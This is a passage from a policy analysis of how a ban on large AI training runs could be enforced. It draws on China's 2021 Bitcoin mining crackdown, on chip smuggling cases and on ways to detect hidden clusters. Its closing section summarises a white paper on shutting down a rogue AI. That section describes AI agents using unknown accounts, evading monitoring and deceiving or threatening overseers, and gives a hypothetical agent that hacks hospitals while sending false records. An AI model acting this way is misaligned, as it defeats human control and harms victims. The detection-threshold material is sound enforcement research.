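
If a halt excluded China, Chinese chipmakers would take over the market. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, had sales of $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 20 per cent in three months, though TSMC's sales were thirteen times as large. China's three biggest contract chipmakers together held 8.5 per cent of the world market, down from a peak of about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The article attributes the decline to China's concentration on older processes while most new demand was for advanced chips.

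These figures cover all kinds of chips and cannot be converted into a number of AI chips, but they show that Chinese factories could not replace TSMC quickly. SMIC has no EUV machines. PauseAI reports that SMIC can make AI chips with older equipment, about three years behind the best, but that many of them are faulty.

Memory may hold China back more than processors. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) increased its share of the DRAM market from 4 per cent to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026, then fell to 9 per cent in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese company among the makers of high-bandwidth memory, and expects CXMT to lose more market share as the Korean companies ship HBM4. If South Korea and the United States stopped making high-bandwidth memory, Chinese processor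 makers would have to rely on stockpiles or on whatever Chinese suppliers could produce.

A ban with a low threshold could fail even if China produced only a modest number of chips. A factory that TSMC would consider a commercial failure might still make 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the House bill's threshold in a month of training. China's participation therefore matters more than its market share suggests. The allied countries would also find it very hard to justify keeping their own factories idle while SMIC was growing by a fifth in a single quarter.

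### Secret factories and restarts

A secret factory is a much smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. PauseAI estimates that a modern factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion. The builder would also need EUV machines, which ASML sells in small numbers and has to keep servicing. Expertise would be needed as well as equipment. Krueger argues that no single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips, which may be why Chinese industrial espionage has not reproduced them.

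Slower AI chips are easier to make. Groq, an American company, designed AI chips for a 14-nanometre process that does not need EUV machines. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous training run, more of the world's older factories would become relevant to a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret factories will eventually become feasible, but point out that a chip factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

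How quickly production could restart depends on what the government had closed. If TSMC kept making phone processors, its staff and machines would stay in working order, and it could probably deliver AI chips within months of permission. SK Hynix's experience in 2026 points the same way. After it had moved some capacity to ordinary memory, exports of high-bandwidth memory from its home provinces nearly doubled in September from the month before, though some of that was a rush to ship before the end of the quarter. An idle plant would take longer, because its engineers would find other jobs and its machines would need attention from ASML. (A strike by the workers could also stop a plant, but only for as long as it lasted.)

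Dismantling the factories would stop production for the longest time, perhaps for the decade or more that Scher and colleagues allow for rebuilding the supply chain. A country that had only recently closed its factories might rebuild them faster, since many of the engineers would still be alive and the designs would still exist. Krueger considers watching former employees for this reason. Dismantling would also end the supply of new phone processors from those plants. Consumers and the Taiwanese government could best tolerate the narrow halt, but a later government could undo it within months.

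## China's closure of its Bitcoin mines in 2021

In 2021 China had the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry and closed most of it within weeks. The mines, like AI training data centres, ran specialised chips day and night in large halls that needed cheap electricity. The closure is the closest precedent for what supporters of a training ban propose.

Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds the next valid answer adds a batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins. The ledger shows how hard each puzzle was and how quickly somebody solved it, so anyone can estimate the total computing power of all miners. Analysts express this total in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

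### The orders of May to September

The central order came from a meeting on the whole financial sector. Vice-Premier Liu He chaired this meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee on 21 May 2021, according to the State Council of China's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021). Global Times' *China re-stresses crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading during high-level meeting* (2021) reports that the committee said it would crack down on both activities to stop individual risks from spreading through society. Energy was another motive. Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report, says officials had concluded that mining was driving up demand for coal in some areas and encouraging dangerous illegal coal extraction.

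Provincial governments had to carry out the closures. Inner Mongolia, a major mining region, published eight draft measures on 25 May. Telecom and internet companies that mined could lose their licences, according to Global Times' *Major Bitcoin mining hub in China issues harsh crackdown measures* (2021). The authorities would also blacklist mining companies and the employees responsible, close internet cafés where they found mining, and act against officials who supported it, according to ForkLog. Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021) connects the draft with the region's plan to cut its energy use. The region had already opened a platform where the public could report miners, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) notes.

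In June the closures reached Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower. On 18 June the provincial authorities gave electricity companies two days to stop supplying 26 suspected mines. The same month the central bank summoned banks and payment companies, which promised to cut off funds for speculative trading (People's Bank of China, *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*, 2021).

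The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, published detailed national rules on mining on 24 September 2021, three months after most of the machines had stopped. It had issued them jointly with the central bank and nine other bodies, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). A political instruction passed down through the provinces had been enough to close the industry. Few governments with independent courts could close an industry before issuing detailed rules, because owners would ask a judge to suspend the closures until the government showed a legal basis for them.

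### Getting officials and landlords to comply

The central government gave local officials a reason to enforce the ban. Its September notice prohibited new mines and made the prohibition a criterion for assessing how well local governments saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Such assessments affect officials' careers in China, so an official who ignored a mine now risked harming their own career.

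Some localities had built mining projects themselves, and some projects were disguised as cloud computing or data centres to escape oversight, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November 2021 the planning commission announced it would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned bodies that mined. Parts of the Chinese state were apparently still mining six months after the central order. The commission also planned punitive electricity prices.

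Shanghai made data centre operators responsible for preventing their customers from mining. An order, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), required every operator in the city to check its own sites, stop any mining by users, and sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. A training ban could use the same method, since officials cannot inspect every data centre weekly, but operators can see how much power and cooling each tenant uses.

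### How much mining stopped

The best record of where mining took place comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at Cambridge University. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards, and a pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects. According to the centre's *Methodology*, three or four pools grouped these addresses by country and sent the centre the totals. These pools covered only 32 to 38 per cent of the world's mining, and most had previously been headquartered in China. The centre assumed that the remaining miners were spread across countries in the same proportions.

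The table combines three of the centre's updates: *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

| Share of world mining | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | About 0 | 35.4% | 18.1% |
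| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen far before the ban, so the ban explains only part of the decline since 2019. The recorded share was close to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3 per cent, or 30.5 EH/s, in September.

Nobody could have found or built that many secret sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped and had been using virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country. The August data placed more than 9 per cent of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland, where Cambridge knew of no significant mines. After the first shock, the miners seem to have felt safe enough to return to local connections, which they prefer because a slow connection loses them some of their rewards.

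As a rough check on this explanation, the centre's figures imply that computing power for Bitcoin mining worldwide grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, only half of China's apparent increase. The rest was probably already running in August but attributed to another country.

Switching off a machine lowers Bitcoin's total computing power, however, whatever address its owner has given. The worldwide total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban, and reached its low of 57.5 EH/s on 27 June. A very large part of China's industry therefore did shut down, even if the zero recorded for July and August was wrong. Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, said it was unclear how many miners had unplugged during those two months, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

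### Where the machines went

Chinese miners were unusually well prepared to move because many of them already moved their machines every year. They spent the dry season in Xinjiang, using mainly coal power, and the rainy season in Sichuan, using hydropower. According to Rauchs, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent as the rains came in 2020. After the ban, miners had to ship their machines further than they had for these seasonal moves.

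The United States gained the most. Its mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The figures do not distinguish between machines moved from China and new ones, and American mining was already growing faster than mining elsewhere before the ban. Mining in Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered mines. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries.

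By 21 December 2021, six months after the low, world mining had almost returned to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record. The ban may have worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint, according to research that the Cambridge centre cites. China could still regard the policy as a success, since it wanted to reduce coal demand and financial risk at home. Supporters of a training ban want to stop dangerous training everywhere, so they would consider the ban a failure if training moved to Texas or Kazakhstan.

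### The covert industry in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ended at January 2022. More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools with data on machine sales and the use of mining control software, so its estimates are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

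These estimates put China at 14.1 per cent of world mining, or 145 EH/s, in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Hashrate Index, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025). Its share was 11.7 per cent, or 125 EH/s, in early 2026 (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026), and 12.2 per cent, or 115 EH/s, in the update's third-quarter edition (Philpot, 2026). Between the two 2026 estimates, China's share rose slightly while its computing power fell, because mining elsewhere shrank faster after the price of bitcoin had halved. Five years after the ban, China was still the third-largest mining country, behind the United States and Russia.

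Much of the covert mining is probably in Xinjiang, which has plentiful energy and remote sites. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) reports that the authorities there tolerated mining as long as operators kept quiet, until some of them boasted about their mines on social media. An inspection followed in December 2025, and its effect is disputed. Jack Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, claimed that at least 400,000 machines had shut down, with about 100 EH/s of computing power. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cites an anonymous source who confirmed the amount and said the central government had begun the inspection.

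Data from the pools suggest a smaller loss. TheEnergyMag found that the steepest falls were at two pools that mainly serve North America, where miners had cut their power use because of a cold snap. Within days the big pools had recovered all but about 20 EH/s, and most of that shortfall was at a single pool of Chinese origin. Hashrate Index's estimate for China also fell by 20 EH/s that quarter. Some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off for the inspection and then quietly returned, which would have no lasting effect on the totals.

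In February 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies issued a new notice on virtual currencies. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026) explains that this notice replaced the 2021 notice on trading but kept the rule that officials must close existing mines and prevent new ones. The paper links the new notice to a revival of speculation in 2025.

In autumn 2025 Russian police seized more than 2,700 mining machines in a raid in St Petersburg, according to a headline reproduced in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). If each machine was as powerful as Kong's figures imply, the raid removed about 0.7 EH/s, less than half a per cent of Russian mining. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its mining grew by a fifth that quarter. Philpot quotes an expert who attributes the growth to the Venezuelan state, which runs most of the country's mines and directs the ban at private competitors.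 A government that banned AI training might also be tempted to exempt its own laboratories.

### How AI training differs

AI training would be harder to hide than mining. Each mining machine works independently and needs only an ordinary internet connection, so an owner can spread a hall full of machines among dozens of sheds. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways Chinese miners avoided detection. A training cluster at a single site needs a power supply that is hard to hide. Splitting the cluster across many sites would slow the run, although methods for training over long distances are improving.

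Interruptions would also cost a secret AI developer more than a miner. A mine can power down instantly, but the AI computing that is replacing mines cannot yet do so, according to a Luxor executive quoted by Philpot. A training run can resume from a saved copy, but very expensive chips would sit idle whenever an inspector came near. Building a mine costs $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt, compared with $8 million to $15 million for an AI site, according to Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*. The higher cost would discourage some people from building secret clusters, but it would also give the owners of legal data centres much more reason to fight a closure in court.

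Checking the result of a training ban would be much harder than checking the mining ban. Bitcoin's ledger showed within days that a large part of world mining had stopped, and it later showed the recovery. There is no public record of the computation used for AI, and a cluster can train a model without any outside connection. If AI companies reported that their training had fallen to zero, as the mining data showed for China in July 2021, the government would have no world total to check the claim against.

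AI chips could leave a country as easily as mining machines did, since air freight costs little compared with a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. They would need suitable buildings in the destination country. Former mines could supply some of the land and electricity, and mining companies have already announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, though their halls need expensive rebuilding first. China acted alone in 2021, and several countries welcomed the miners. An agreement covering every country with enough spare electricity would leave owners nowhere to move their chips, but it would have to be in force before the closures began, because the miners found new hosts within weeks.

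The reward for breaking a ban on Bitcoin mining or AI training grows as others comply. The Bitcoin network issues new coins at a nearly constant rate, however many machines compete for them, because it makes the mining puzzle easier when miners leave. If a fraction *q* of the world's mining power stops, each remaining machine soon earns 1/(1 − *q*) times as many coins. The 38 per cent fall in mining power in June 2021 therefore meant about 60 per cent more coins for each machine still running. No such formula gives the gain from breaking a training ban, but it would also grow, because a developer who secretly kept training would pull further ahead of competitors who had stopped.

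A ban on AI training could also withstand much less evasion than China's mining ban. Covert mines with an eighth of the world's mining power were only a nuisance to the Chinese government. If an eighth of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips escaped control, that would be about 2.5 million chips, enough for about 25 clusters of 100,000. Clusters of that size would be far easier to find than sheds full of mining machines, but a training ban could fail if the authorities missed one.

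## Smuggled chips and hidden clusters

Whether the authorities would find a hidden cluster depends on how well they can track AI chips that companies have already sold. The United States has been trying to do something similar since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its aim is narrower than a training ban's, because a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore needs no licence as long as the chips do not go on to China. But officials face the same difficulty, because the chips are small and valuable and their owners may lie about where they are.

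### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations by November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In a typical case, a company in Southeast Asia buys servers legally, and someone then ships them to China under false papers.

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder and two associates with having a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million of them went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). When a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the group allegedly showed him dummies because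 the real ones had already left for China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Dummy servers can evidently fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers. Making each server run a test computation would be a better check, and a training ban would need something like it.

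Greg Lui, who owned a small computer company near Los Angeles, is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024. The FBI alleges that he sold them to the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). One $7.6 million order was for 27 servers with H100 chips. The paperwork listed Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an associate later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

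The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how slowly such cases can move. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024. In June 2025 officials visited it and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. A Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China or in places Nvidia did not check.

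| Case | Reported to have gone to China | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | At least $510 million of servers | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation, no charges |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | About 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | Four people charged in November 2025 |

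Most of these figures are still allegations. The reports mention authorities stopping chips in transit in only one of the five cases. Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in property, had two further shipments under way, with ten supercomputers and 50 newer chips, when officials intervened, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Prosecution may deter the next smuggler, but American police cannot recover chips that have reached China.

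Other governments have also brought charges. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, and Singapore charged three in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. A training ban would depend heavily on such countries because servers pass through them while there is still a legal owner whom authorities can question.

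### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates start from known cases and try to correct for unknown ones. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used this method to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

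Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and covers the period up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

That range is wide mainly because the fraction of smuggling that has come to light is unknown. The true total is the number of chips in public allegations, multiplied by the fraction of those that really reached China and divided by the fraction of all smuggling that has come to light. The cases that Epoch AI lists add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the total is about 560,000. Still assuming that half reached China, the total is 1.4 million if only a tenth of smuggling has come to light, and 176,000 if four-fifths has. Epoch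 AI takes a quarter as its central value, partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Epoch AI checked its estimate with a second one from the Chinese side of the trade, multiplying the number of dealers by their likely sales. The median was about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the method based on known cases. The agreement is encouraging, but the second method uses parts of the CNAS model, so Epoch AI's results are not independent of CNAS's.

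The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the small agency responsible for stopping this trade, had about $55 million a year for enforcing export controls, according to CNAS, while smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the bureau's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million, which is about the price of 10,000 H100s.

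A training ban that China had joined would be easier to enforce than export controls in one respect. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers can sell them openly there. Under a joint ban the trade would be illegal in both countries, and Chinese police could act against dealers who are beyond the reach of American investigators. But a ban could tolerate much less smuggling. If 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power leaks to China under export controls, the United States keeps most of its lead. Under a training ban, the same leak of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 each.

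### Checking where a chip is

The authorities could react sooner if chips reported their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. A modern AI chip can prove its identity by signing the reply with a secret cryptographic key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China if the server is in Kuala Lumpur.

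Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, so it could cover at least some chips already in use. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in the chip's place, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think location checks strong enough for a treaty would probably need more secure chips.

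Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not force companies to build location tracking or a remote off switch into their chips, and it accepted some of their existing security practices as sufficient, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to put the act into the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The defence bill still has to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

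An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the same week as the agreement in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. This makes the technical objection much weaker, at least for customers who cooperate.

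Under a training ban, location checks would mostly help the authorities track chips held by legal owners. A chip in a hidden cluster would not respond, so the authorities would learn that it was missing and who had it last, but not where it was. That would be a good start for an investigation. The checks would not alert them to chips that went missing before the checks began, including the several hundred thousand that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

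### What satellites and power records reveal

When a chip's paper trail ends, investigators have to look for the building that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail. They started from Epoch AI's search of public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, which had located the sites of about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (15 per cent). Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government that could demand records would do much better.

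It is easier to find out who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. Epoch AI identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

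Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

The most useful clue in these images is the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat.

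| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings that look similar from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, the floor area of a supermarket. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. Towers are uneconomic below 5 to 10 megawatts, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would normally use air-cooled chillers, which attract no attention. A cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

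Power records become less useful in the same way. A training cluster uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and Bitcoin mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 Bitcoin mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. An investigator who finds a steady load of 10 megawatts has reason to visit but no proof. A cluster using 0.1 megawatts can't be picked out from millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Investigators also need the electricity company to cooperate, and it has no record of a site that generates its own power.

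Other methods can confirm a suspected site but are poor for finding one. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even at an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little because the chips exchange their results inside the building.

All these limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that concealment needs much more study.

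The figure of 10,000 is also somewhat uncertain, because it rests on Clymer's analysis alone and four missed sites are a small sample. It reflects what one researcher could find with public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find considerably smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards, which might be able to contribute to a forbidden run, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

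### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100 that achieves 40 per cent of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so *n* such chips complete a run of *C* FLOP in *C* / (4 × 10¹⁴ × *n*) seconds. Ten thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
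| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

Even at the faster speed that the draft treaty assumes, the 16 chips it would leave unmonitored are nearly harmless by themselves.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which might be just small enough for satellites to miss, could exceed the limits in both the draft treaty and the House bill within a month. But it would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the computation used for GPT-4. The largest training runs use ten times as many chips, so a secret developer with a cluster this size would struggle to overtake the best existing models unless it also had better methods.

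The cases show that smugglers can obtain this many chips. If each of the 27 servers in Lui's order held the usual eight chips, the order contained 216 H100s, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in about four and a half months. Lui was arrested at least 21 months after the last alleged shipments, long enough for four such runs. At that order's price per chip, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. This figure is rough because some of his servers held older chips, but prosecutors are in effect accusing one small trader of supplying enough hardware for a cluster close to the limit of what satellites can find. It is not known whether the buyers put the chips together in one place.

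Several small sites might also carry out a large training run together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of data centres with about 5,000 chips each. Each would use about 5 megawatts and could look like an ordinary business. Partly for this reason, they recommend that governments concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Tracking works well for new chips, but the authorities would still have to find those that had already disappeared.

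### Informants

The published accounts of the smuggling cases rest on ordinary detective work. Investigators used bank records and emails against Lui, and sales records and a visit in the Megaspeed case. Journalists learned about the Chinese market by talking to dealers, some of whom described their orders in detail. People who handle the chips know who paid and what the machines are for, which a satellite cannot show.

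One informant can also expose years of smuggling. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because the arrest of a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments. This comes too late for export controls, since the chips are already abroad. Under a training ban that covered every major country, police could use the same information to seize the chips.

The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people involved. Suppose each person who knows about a cluster has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. A secret shared by 50 people then has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of lasting a year, while one shared by five people has a 90 per cent chance. The 2 per cent is illustrative, and would be much lower in a country that imprisoned informants' families. Small clusters are harder to spot by satellite and, because they need few staff, are also less likely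 to be reported. A worried engineer has time to reconsider during a 290-day training run, but a three-day run may be over before anyone reads the engineer's report.

Paying informants might bring in more reports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers and require the Commerce Department to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. CNAS calculates that a similar programme for financial fraud has helped the US government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards paid out of fines would not work against a government that ran its own hidden cluster, because nobody could fine it. Other countries would have to pay the informant and offer them a safe place to live.

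Rivals can monitor each other by satellite from the first day, because this requires neither brave informants nor anyone's permission. Satellites can also help inspectors list sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. If one team of inspectors could visit 100 sites a year, 14 teams could visit all of them annually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, and inspecting them all would take up to 300 teams. Neither list would include a cluster hidden in another kind of building. For large sites, the authorities should probably use satellites first and informants second. For clusters below about 1,000 chips, they would have little besides informants and sales records.

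### Why seizing nearly all the chips may not be enough

Recovering 99 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, which law enforcement would usually count as a success, would leave about 200,000 missing, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. To leave fewer than 10,000 chips outside their control, the authorities would have to find more than 99.95 per cent. If 660,000 H100-equivalents have already gone to China illegally, the authorities would start well below that level.

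This arithmetic overstates the danger in one way, because missing chips matter only if somebody can gather them. Two hundred thousand chips spread among thousands of small companies and universities, most of which have a few servers and no wish to break the law, would not amount to a forbidden training run. A developer who tried to buy them up would have to approach many strangers, any of whom might report the attempt for a reward. The worst case is a government or rich company that held back 10,000 chips from the start, and so would not need to buy any. It would already have the building and the staff, and the only sign would be a gap in somebody's records.

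Those records could not be accurate enough to reveal the gap by themselves. An error of 0.1 per cent in the world's production and sales figures would hide 20,000 chips. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, owners would report about a million broken chips annually, and some of those might still work. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until somebody certifies its destruction. Without that rule, an owner could build a hidden cluster from chips recorded as thrown away.

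## Switching off a data centre in the United States

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity at short notice, though doing so looks like the simplest way to stop a cluster once they have found it. The white paper, from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, concerns an emergency in which an AI system already in use has escaped its owner's control and officials want to stop it fast. A training ban would give officials more time and an easier target, so the paper's findings apply to a ban only in part.

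### Six ways to stop a runaway system

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses and put cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
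| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal authority |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

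There is already some evidence against the first two rungs. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) have acquired and used accounts that their operators didn't know about, and have shown signs in tests that they may be able to evade monitoring.

Officials would consider the sixth rung only after the others had failed. According to the paper, the developer might refuse or be unable to act, the system might be using the developer's own monitoring and passwords against the developer, or people might argue for too long about whether the system was out of control. A capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

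The paper illustrates this with a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading model and adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on rented capacity in a colocation centre, which houses many companies' servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and extracts money disguised as consulting fees, while sending the firm false records of its activity. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

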